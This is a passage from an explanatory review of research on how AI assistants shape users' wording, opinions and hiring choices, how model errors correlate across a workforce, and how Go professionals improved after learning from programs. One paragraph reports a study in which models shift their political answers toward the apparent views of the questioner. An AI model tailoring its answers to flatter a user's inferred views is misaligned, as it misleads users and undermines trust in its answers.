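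Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common and eight became less common. The researchers also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had been released on each of them. They found no comparable rise after any of these dates, so a trend already under way is an unlikely explanation.

This is fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people talk, but it does not show how the words reached them. Nobody knows which speakers had used ChatGPT, and some may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or from an article that a chatbot had helped to write. An earlier study, *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that words such as "significant" became more common in both the abstracts and the talks at machine-learning conferences. It does not show that the speakers' own vocabulary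 changed, because they may have been reading from notes that a chatbot had polished.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped below the predicted level in several categories, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. By then the press had made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI writing, and newer GPT models used it less. Speakers can avoid a word they know marks them as AI users, but they have no such reason to drop a habit that nobody has pointed out. Almost nobody in the picture game noticed theirs.

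### When sameness does little harm

Shared conventions help readers. A manager with 20 requests for leave can answer them faster if the dates and the reason are always in the same place, and a nurse can find a drug dose sooner in a standard note. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask readers which texts they preferred, so their results show that the emails became more alike but not that they got worse. The case for variety is stronger for the texts on food and festivals, which were meant to express something personal.

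People writing in a second language have more to gain. The Indian writers finished their texts in 35% less time with AI, and the range of their vocabulary rose to the American level. That rise counts as homogenization in the experiment, but an English teacher might well call it progress. Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them means deciding whose English is the standard. Yakura and colleagues point out that chatbots make formal English easier for non-native speakers, but that typical chatbot words may now make the people who use them look less competent.

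Better instructions can restore some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling images. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not check whether the metaphors were good. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that the quality and similarity of student essays rose together, but that a different prompt for the same model could make the essays more varied instead.

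An assistant can also ask questions instead of offering answers. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after an AI questioned them about their first attempts. AI suggestions narrowed the range of ideas on the Alternate Uses Task but not when people were inventing products, perhaps because a product has to meet a need, and people see that need differently.

Most users will never write a special prompt, so these remedies depend largely on the companies that design the assistants. For that reason, Jiang and colleagues want developers to train models for variety, although Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company could reword users' requests automatically. Switching between models looks less promising because the 66 models shared so many gaps.

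In some experiments, AI did not make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people saw example ideas before doing the Alternate Uses Task. Including AI ideas among the examples made the group's own ideas more varied, without changing their average creativity. In Kumar's experiment, the groups' ideas were about equally varied while the AI was helping, apparently because people made little use of its suggestions. In both experiments, people read the AI's ideas and then wrote their own. The Indian and American writers, by contrast, had an assistant that finished their sentences, and they could accept its words with one key press.

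## Attitudes and value judgments taken from AI suggestions

The Indian writers whose assistant completed their sentences wrote emails that sounded more American, but nobody asked whether their opinions had also changed. No measurement can show that someone's view of the death penalty is wrong in the way that a biopsy can show that a diagnosis is wrong. Researchers therefore check whether people's views have moved towards the AI's side, compared with a control group or with their own earlier views.

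### Essays written with a one-sided assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in its favour, and a critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Few people pasted the suggestions wholesale. Those with an assistant wrote, on average, 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from it. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who worked with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared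 with 35% of those who wrote alone.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the experiment, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They also could not tell whether reading the arguments would have changed people's minds just as much. Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, addressed both limitations in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Their two experiments had 2,582 participants in total, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

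In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to hide the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had written with the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those who had written alone. This is about the same as half the people moving one step, for example from "not sure" to the mildest yes.

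The suggestions also shifted people's attitudes more than the list did, so the arguments alone probably do not explain the whole effect. But people may have skimmed the list, which they saw once, whereas each suggestion appeared where they were looking, when they needed something to say. Testing how many arguments each group remembered would help separate the effect of writing from the effect of paying attention.

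About 30% of people accepted none of the suggested words, yet their attitudes shifted too. They are not a random group, because they chose to refuse the suggestions, but this probably strengthens the finding. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accept nothing are likely to start further from its position than the average person in the control group.

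The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view," and the assistant continued the sentence by saying it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group did not.

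Few people noticed the assistant's slant or its influence on them. Roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their argument. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people noticed the slant when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% noticed it when the assistant contradicted them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have reduced the effect of misinformation. They told some people before the task that the suggestions would be biased, and told others right after it. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Warnings have worked against learned errors in the tissue task, perhaps because people there knew a rule for checking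 each label, whereas people writing an essay on fracking have no such rule.

### Why writing can change a belief

Williams-Ceci suggests three explanations, all based on older findings that people's writing can change their attitudes. People may feel uncomfortable when their opinion conflicts with what they have just written, and so adjust the opinion (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion partly from what they wrote, much as an outside reader would (self-perception). Or writing for one side may leave its arguments fresh in their memory when they answer the survey (biased scanning).

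The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, which differ in how long the effect should last. If it depends on the arguments being fresh in memory, it should fade fairly soon, but someone who has concluded that they oppose fracking may still hold that view after forgetting the essay. The survey came too soon after the writing to show which happens.

People who accepted no suggested words seem hard to fit into any of the three, but they may still have adopted the assistant's topics in their own words, as people did in Bhat and colleagues' study. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments alone persuaded people, because the slant appeared in the first sentences and did not grow as people read more suggestions. This is good evidence about how suggestions shape a text but weaker evidence about beliefs, which the researchers measured only after people had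 finished writing.

Self-perception should matter most for people without firm views, which would include many trainees. Someone writing their first rejection letter or performance review probably has weaker convictions about how to do it than most adults have about the death penalty. A trainee would also use the assistant for months rather than for one essay. But trainees have colleagues who read their letters and object to them, while the participants were online volunteers with no reason to discuss their essays with anyone. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with trainees or tested whether the shift lasts for weeks.

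### Hiring with biased recommendations

Recruiters make value judgments when they decide which of several qualified people deserves an interview. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and helped to disguise the purpose of the study. Participants who did not pick him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

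All participants filled the first vacancy without AI. For the next three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had made up to look like an AI's: one neutral set, one moderately biased and one severely biased, in random order. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased set either matched the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates in a simulation or reversed them.

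| Recommendations | Chose a white majority, high-status jobs | Chose a white majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted severe bias only a little.

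The 90% figure sounds more extreme than it is, because participants had to leave out one of four equally good people. If 90% of participants choose two white candidates and one non-white candidate, and 10% do the reverse, each candidate's chance of an interview is

white: (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) / 2 = 95%

non-white: (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 2 = 55%

With an even split, everyone's chance would be 75%. A gap of 40 percentage points between equally qualified people is still very large. The same calculation gives a gap of 25 points for the moderate bias.

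The task also made it easy to accept the advice, because doing so didn't lower the quality of participants' choices. Each participant saw only one severely biased set, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. Still, the recommendations swayed even people who rated them as poor. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, though that analysis was exploratory.

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a race with high or low status. The evidence for this is weak. The test's effect seemed to differ between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the follow-up comparisons was statistically significant.

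The experiment shows that people follow biased advice. It doesn't show whether they learn a preference from it, because the vacancy without AI always came first. A recruiter who had used a biased tool for a year might keep the same bias in interviews without a tool, or might go back to choosing evenly. Ending with a fifth vacancy without recommendations would have given a first indication of which happens.

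### Advice that strengthens or reverses a stereotype

Wilson's participants chose evenly without advice, but *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) started with a bias that people already had. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits that fitted their first impression. Each trait had a score for how strongly people associate it with men or women. Working alone, participants tended to choose "male" traits for men and "female" traits for women.

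Participants then judged new faces with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. These were highlighted traits in two experiments and short character descriptions by GPT-3.5 in the other two. Recommendations that matched the stereotypes strengthened participants' bias, while those that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it, so that participants chose more "male" traits for women than for men.

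Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against a stereotype generally has less influence than advice that supports it. In the second experiment with highlighted traits, participants' final bias was 46% as strong as the bias in the stereotyped recommendations, but only 29% as strong as the bias in the reversed ones. However, this comparison ignores where people started. Those who saw stereotyped advice were already leaning its way, while the others first had to overcome their own bias. Suppose that both kinds of advice moved people by the same amount, s, from the same starting bias, b, with both measured as shares of the bias in the recommendations. Then

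s + b = 0.46 and s − b = 0.29, so s ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0.09

A starting bias of about 9% could therefore produce the whole gap, even if both kinds of advice were equally persuasive. If they were, that would encourage anyone who hopes to use an assistant to counter prejudice.

Neutral descriptions removed participants' bias in one experiment but not in the next, where GPT-3.5 could choose its own wording. Participants could see the advice throughout, so these experiments also don't show whether any change in their impressions would have lasted without it.

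### The slant that models have by default

Researchers had deliberately biased most of these assistants. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary models in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asking 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts, and the raters did not know which model had written an answer. On average, the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from the liberal side than from the conservative side, but those of xAI's Grok did not. The lean varied by issue, and on a few issues most of the models' answers appealed more to conservatives.

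Studies using questionnaires and role-play also found left-leaning tendencies in AI models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and all except Grok fell between +19 and +39. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found a left-libertarian tendency in larger models, but notes that this does not prove that every model has a stable preference.

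A model's slant also depends on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models that all leaned left by default. When the questioner appeared to be a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. In the paper's interpretation, the models were adapting to their audience, though part of the difference may arise because a model that already leans left has more room to move right. Either way, two trainees with different politics may get differently slanted answers from the same assistant.

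Writing assistants usually follow the user's lead. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. When the request specified no position, GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, whereas Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50. When the request specified a side, each model took that side in at least half of its texts on at least 97% of the issues. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 also began to agree with people who argued strongly against its assigned view, so the researchers had to insert a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence to keep it to that view. That assistant therefore kept to its position more than an ordinary assistant would. An ordinary one would probably have less influence on a writer who already had a clear view, but a beginner with no clear view would give it no position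 to follow.

*BiasLab* (2026) found that models also lean consistently to one side on workplace questions, including remote work, the structure of the working week and gaps in a candidate's employment history. The models uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, so a new personnel officer who asks a chatbot whether to adopt an AI hiring tool is likely to be told that it is a good idea.

For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, researchers asked 27 image generators for pictures of people without mentioning looks. Enough images were rated from 23 of the generators to compare them with photographs of real people, and human raters judged the faces from all 23 to be more attractive. Scoring software gave faces generated as white the highest attractiveness scores on average and faces generated as Nigerian the lowest. The software may itself be biased towards white faces, but the gap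 it measured between white and Black people was much smaller in real photographs.

Direct measurements of models' moral views are harder to find than measurements of their political views. Much of the evidence on cultural leanings is about style and content, as in the study of Indian and American writers.

### Whether ordinary use passes the slant on

An experiment with history summaries suggests that an unintended slant can shift readers' opinions, though only slightly. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests over ethnic representation. One group read Wikipedia's version. Another read a version by GPT-4o, which the researchers told to write as a historian and teacher, with no political instructions. The other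 two groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

Participants then gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, readers of the default AI summaries 3.57, and readers of the deliberately liberal summaries 3.67. The unintended slant in the default summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberate slant. The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, perhaps because the effect was too small to detect in smaller groups.

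A tenth of a point is only about a fifth of the shift in the autocomplete experiments, but the two are not directly comparable because these participants only read text and didn't write any. GPT-4o's summaries made readers more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, so the result doesn't show which version was fairer. Shu and colleagues tested only two events, although they found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar ones in a liberal way.

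Seeing AI-generated faces can also affect how people judge job candidates. In an experiment with 570 people, participants who had seen attractive AI-generated faces rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and put fewer of them forward for interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers chose the AI faces for their attractiveness, so a random set from the same generators might have a smaller effect.

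These slants may change. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues note that developers now tune their models against their own tests of neutrality.

### Whether a model can teach fairer norms than a mentor

A slant towards fairness or courtesy may be what a beginner needs, and human mentors are not neutral either. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names. A trainee who learned from those employers could have learned their preferences. Wilson sees a "bright side" in people's willingness to follow recommendations, since well-tuned models could lead them to less biased decisions.

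Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, had 672 people evaluate two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John", in writing, with an assistant that completed their sentences. For some participants, the assistant described Jennifer in terms that people usually associate with men, such as "analytical" and "ambitious". For others, it described her as warm and supportive, or used neutral terms. Its suggestions about John were always neutral.

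With neutral suggestions, participants offered Jennifer an average of $984 less than John. When the suggestions emphasized her competence, the gap fell to $356 and was no longer statistically significant. Liu, Lee and Bai conclude that the assistant eliminated the gap, but the evidence for a change is weak. The published tests imply standard errors of about $309 and $327 for the two gaps, so the standard error of the difference between them is

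√(309² + 327²) ≈ $450

The gap shrank by $628, which is only 1.4 standard errors. The gap was also smaller with the stereotyped suggestions ($671) than with the neutral ones, which is hard to explain except by chance. The share of participants who chose to hire Jennifer rose from 41.5% with the neutral suggestions to 44.6% with the competent ones, which could also be chance.

With neutral suggestions, about 67% of participants said they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, but only 57% did when the assistant had emphasized her competence. Liu, Lee and Bai see signs of a backlash against women who seem assertive. A simpler possible explanation is that the assistant suggested fewer warm words about her and some unflattering ones, such as that she "takes charge too much". An assistant that called her both capable and kind might prevent this drop.

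Current hiring models are not reliably fairer than people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than AI alone did, and that more deliberation made them fairer still. Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) found that some systems discriminated by race and gender, especially against Black men. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a hiring simulation in which models could be more biased than people and produced stereotypes of their own.

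The case for learning courtesy from an assistant is somewhat better. Customers were friendlier to support agents who used one, although its standard of good English was American. Stray and colleagues also had GPT write answers that gave each side of an issue one short paragraph. Approval from the two sides differed by less than five percentage points on average, and people approved of these answers almost as much as answers that took their side. A trainee who handles complaints about a disputed policy could learn from such answers the useful habit of presenting both sides briefly. But GPT used this format because the researchers asked for it, so an employer would need to ask for it too.

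An employer can also check a model before any trainee uses it, for example by giving it résumés that differ only in the name. *BiasLab* notes that New York City already requires an independent bias audit before employers use automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions. Employers could give the same résumés to the senior recruiters who mentor trainees, but a recruiter who knows about the test can behave differently during it, and a clean result for one mentor doesn't show that another is unbiased.

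## From one learner to a whole workforce

A recruiter who picks up a mentor's prejudice will probably work beside colleagues who had other mentors and may object to it. Colleagues are less likely to object if the whole office learned from the same AI assistant.

### Ten mentors or one model

A small calculation illustrates the difference. Only one of its numbers comes from an experiment, in which medical students had a 26% error rate on the type of tissue sample their AI had mislabelled, once they were working without it.

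Suppose that a job involves ten equally common types of case. In one workplace, ten mentors each make a systematic mistake on a different type, and each beginner learns from one mentor, assigned at random. In another, every beginner learns from the same AI model, which makes a systematic mistake on one type. Beginners repeat their teacher's mistake on 26% of cases of that type and get everything else right. In both workplaces, the average beginner is wrong on

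10% × 26% = 2.6% of cases

Now suppose that two colleagues judge the same case without conferring. With ten mentors, the chance that both are wrong is

2.6% × 2.6% ≈ 0.07%

With one model, both colleagues have trouble with the same type of case, so the chance is

10% × 26% × 26% ≈ 0.68%

| | Ten mentors | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the average beginner gets wrong | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Cases two colleagues both get wrong | 0.07% | 0.68% |
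| Share of a beginner's errors that a colleague would catch | 97% | 74% |
| Cases a majority of three colleagues gets wrong | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Asking two more colleagues and taking a vote removes more than 90% of the errors in the workplace with mentors, but only about a third in the workplace with one model. A much larger vote would still work in the one-model workplace, because 74% of colleagues get the difficult type right. If more than half made the same mistake, adding voters would make the majority more likely to be wrong. The medical students given misleading explanations chose the wrong answer those explanations supported on about 64% of questions, so a vote among them would usually have confirmed it.

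But a shared mistake is easier to find from outside. A manager who checks 50 cases of each type against reliable answers would expect about 13 errors on the model's weak type and none on the others. With ten mentors, the same check would show about one error on every type, which looks like ordinary carelessness. Once it found the model's mistake, the company could correct one model instead of ten people, although anyone who had already learned the mistake might keep making it.

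The calculation probably exaggerates the contrast. Mentors in one profession often studied the same textbooks and share some mistakes, and most beginners learn from several people. A mentor's mistake may also be easier or harder to pick up than a machine's, and the experiment with sad and happy faces did not settle which.

### How many people share the teacher

The calculation also assumes that everyone in the second workplace learned from the model. If only a share u of the staff did, and the rest learned from the ten mentors, two colleagues are both wrong on

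0.68% × [u² + (1 − u²) / 10]

of cases. The u² is the chance that both learned from the model. For any other pair, the two teachers have the same weak spot one time in ten.

According to Gallup, 16% of US employees used AI daily at work as of August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. If the daily users had all learned from one model and were spread evenly across workplaces, the formula would give 0.08%, hardly more than with mentors alone. About two-thirds of US doctors reportedly use the same chatbot, and that share would give 0.34%. Because the effect grows with the square of adoption, a national average is a poor guide to the risk in a profession that mostly uses one product.

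These surveys do not show how many of the users are beginners. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of US workers use AI for work at least monthly. The time it saves them rises steeply with seniority, and 9% of workers account for more than half of the hours saved. The people who rely on AI most may therefore be experienced staff, who have more knowledge for checking its output but also train newcomers. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that most people who use AI frequently say they collaborate as much as before, which is mildly reassuring because they can still get a second opinion.

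### Whether a different model would catch the mistake

An employer could try to restore some independence by having staff use models from different companies. How well this works depends on how often the models fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of models' errors. On a public set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

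On the first set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and the estimates imply agreement of about 74% for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models may agree more because the questions they still get wrong tend to have an especially tempting wrong option. Some of those questions may also have a faulty answer key, in which case the models agree because they are right.

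These models are now old, but newer tests show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models outvoting strong ones could explain part of that shortfall, but shared errors must also have lowered the vote's accuracy a good deal. If 15 models were each right just 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

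A model's confidence doesn't reliably signal errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that the models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. One of the comparisons had only 12 shared errors, so the overlap could still be chance.

How often two wrong models agree is also an incomplete guide to the value of a second opinion, because it leaves out the cases where only one model was wrong and the second would have helped. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that includes these cases. Among pairs of answers with at least one error, it is the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. By this measure, pairs of beginners in the workplace with mentors would score about 1%, and pairs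 in the workplace with one model about 15%.

Shared errors also affect people outside the workplace. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit, and careful human recruiters would have agreed on that. But an applicant whom one model undervalues is much less likely to find a firm that disagrees.

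None of these tests includes people, so they can't show whether ten models agree more than ten mentors would. *The One-Word Census* (2026) offers a rough comparison on questions with no right answer. It asked 105 models to name one member of a category, such as a tree, and compared their answers with the first answers people gave. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of people's. But when asked for a country, 66% of the people, who were Americans, named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. People who share a background, as members of a profession do, can therefore give more uniform answers than models.

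### Mistakes on easy questions

Current models still get some easy questions wrong. A beginner can often check an easy answer, but a user who has just watched a model solve a hard problem may not think to do so.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted a success only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

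The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the questions are harder for models than a random set of easy ones would be. The gap between 97% and 86% is more informative. When one success in several tries was enough, the five models scored 100%, so they could answer the questions but did not do so every time. A beginner probably learns little from such occasional errors, as with the random errors in the moving-dots experiment.

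Errors in reading images look more systematic. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly's test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, eight models each tried 2,876 questions three times, and on 16% of the questions no model was ever right. No model was best at everything, so a second one would catch some mistakes, but staff who consulted all eight would still not have found the answers to that 16%. Shared blind spots are therefore a greater concern for trainees who learn to read images with an assistant than for people who use one to draft letters.

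### A profession that learned from machines

The board game Go provides a record of what happened when a whole profession gained access to a better teacher. Professionals study with Go programs but play official games without them, so years of published games show how they play unaided.

The program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in March 2016, and other programs of similar strength became available over the next year. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, a later program called KataGo chose its best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's actual move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between the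 two chances in percentage points. A move that leaves a 52% chance of winning where the best move would have left 55% scores 97.

Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Familiar moves improved by an average of 0.60 percentage points of winning chances. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if these gains add up, the improvement is worth about 18 percentage points against an opponent who has not improved.

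Players also became more original. The researchers identified the move in each game at which its sequence first differed from every earlier game in the record. After 2016, that move tended to come sooner. Novel moves also improved more than familiar ones. Earlier, they had been 0.61 points worse than familiar moves on average, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse. Novel moves thus became almost as good as familiar ones, which is a more modest result than the paper's title suggests.

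Players might have memorized the programs' moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before, so players can hardly have memorized a reply, yet quality rose there as well.
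- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, and found the same improvement.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, dated just before the change. If players had been copying such games, their moves would no longer have counted as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

The first test is weak on its own, since a player could have memorized KataGo's second choice or another program's first. Together, the tests make pure memorization unlikely. There was no comparison group of professionals without programs, but it would be a strange coincidence if something else had ended 66 years of near-stagnation just then. Shin and colleagues note that a second team also found that move quality had improved (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*).

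The analysis compares players with their own earlier play, so a new generation of stronger professionals cannot explain the rise by itself. But the main results are averages, which don't show whether weaker players caught up, as the less skilled support agents did, or the best pulled further ahead.

Whether players' styles converged is also uncertain. If everyone had adopted the same new openings move for move, those openings would soon have stopped counting as new, and games would again have taken longer to depart from earlier ones. The rise in novelty is therefore evidence against move-for-move copying. But players could have come to favour the same few ideas, in slightly different orders or on different parts of the board, and each game would still count as original. Comparing different players' openings within each year would test this better. Shin and colleagues leave changes in style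 to future research.

Go is close to a best case for learning from a shared AI teacher. Go programs play better than any human, players soon see from a game who chose better moves, and professionals have strong reasons to study hard. A support agent or a junior doctor has a less reliable teacher and often never learns how a case turned out.

### Whether a lesson passes from person to person

Every professional Go player could go back to the program whenever they wanted. Researchers can test whether people retain what a machine taught them once it is gone by using a transmission chain, in which each person learns from the one before. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) used one in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, which Shin and colleagues cite as a rare study of whether people adopt an AI's ideas. The algorithm introduced a better strategy than people's own, but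 the human learners further along the chain did not retain it.

The contrast with Go suggests that continued access to the machine may matter more than the quality of its lesson. For the same reason, errors may fade as they pass from person to person. Suppose a beginner learns a mistake from a model and makes it in 26% of the relevant cases, and that each person passes mistakes on as effectively as the model did. The next learner would make it in about 7% of those cases (26% of 26%), and the one after that in about 2%. In an office where everyone uses the model, every new arrival would make it in 26%.

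If this is roughly right, most of the spread comes from the model teaching each person directly, and a mistake should become rarer once the company corrects the model and new people join. A mistake that suits people's existing habits could last longer than a clever strategy that doesn't. A mistake could also last longer if someone has written it into a manual or code base, or if it has entered the next model's training data.

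### A model of skill and adoption

Experiments have followed learners for weeks or months at most, so some researchers use mathematics to explore what could happen over a longer period. In October 2026, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, described an imaginary population whose members do a task either alone or with AI. The simplest version has these quantities:

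- x is the share of people who use AI.
- s is a person's skill at working alone. It runs from a minimum, η, up to 1.
- b_h is what a fully skilled person gains by working alone. Someone with skill s gains b_h × s.
- b_a is what the first person to use AI gains. The gain shrinks to b_a − cx as others join in, because AI-assisted work is then less original. The size of c sets how much that matters.

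People who work alone gradually approach full skill, while the skill of people who use AI gradually falls to η. Each person occasionally looks at how someone else works and is more likely to copy them if their way of working has a higher payoff.

Two feedbacks pull in opposite directions. As more people use AI, the average skill falls, so working alone pays less and AI attracts still more people. But AI-assisted work also becomes more alike and loses value, which pushes people back towards working alone. Once skills have settled, average skill is 1 − (1 − η)x, and the advantage of using AI over working alone is

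b_a − b_h + Γx, where Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

Adoption reinforces itself when Γ is positive, meaning the loss of skill outweighs the loss of originality. The population then has a tipping point if b_a lies between b_hη + c and b_h. Below the tipping point, people gradually return to working alone, and above it, everyone ends up using AI.

With b_h = 1, η = 0, c = 0.25 and b_a = 0.6, the advantage of AI is −0.4 + 0.75x, which is zero when

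x = 0.4 / 0.75 ≈ 53%

With these numbers, the population can get stuck in a bad state. When everyone works alone at full skill, each person gains 1. When everyone uses AI, each gains 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, but nobody wants to go back, because their unpractised skill is now worth nothing.

People in the model also switch methods at random, at a rate m, so a tipping point requires Γ to exceed 8m. With m = 0.002, if the benefit of AI, b_a, rises slowly, the population stays mostly unaided until b_a reaches about 0.93, then switches to AI. It switches back only if b_a falls to about 0.33. With these numbers, if the AI is worth more than a fully skilled person, there is no tipping point and nearly everyone adopts the AI.

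This version treats everyone who works alone as having average skill. In fact, people who keep working alone stay good at it, so they have less reason to switch. Frigerio and colleagues capture this with a ratio, ρ, which compares how long people stick with one way of working with how long their skills take to adjust. It changes the feedback to

Γ = b_h(1 − η) / (1 + ρ) − c

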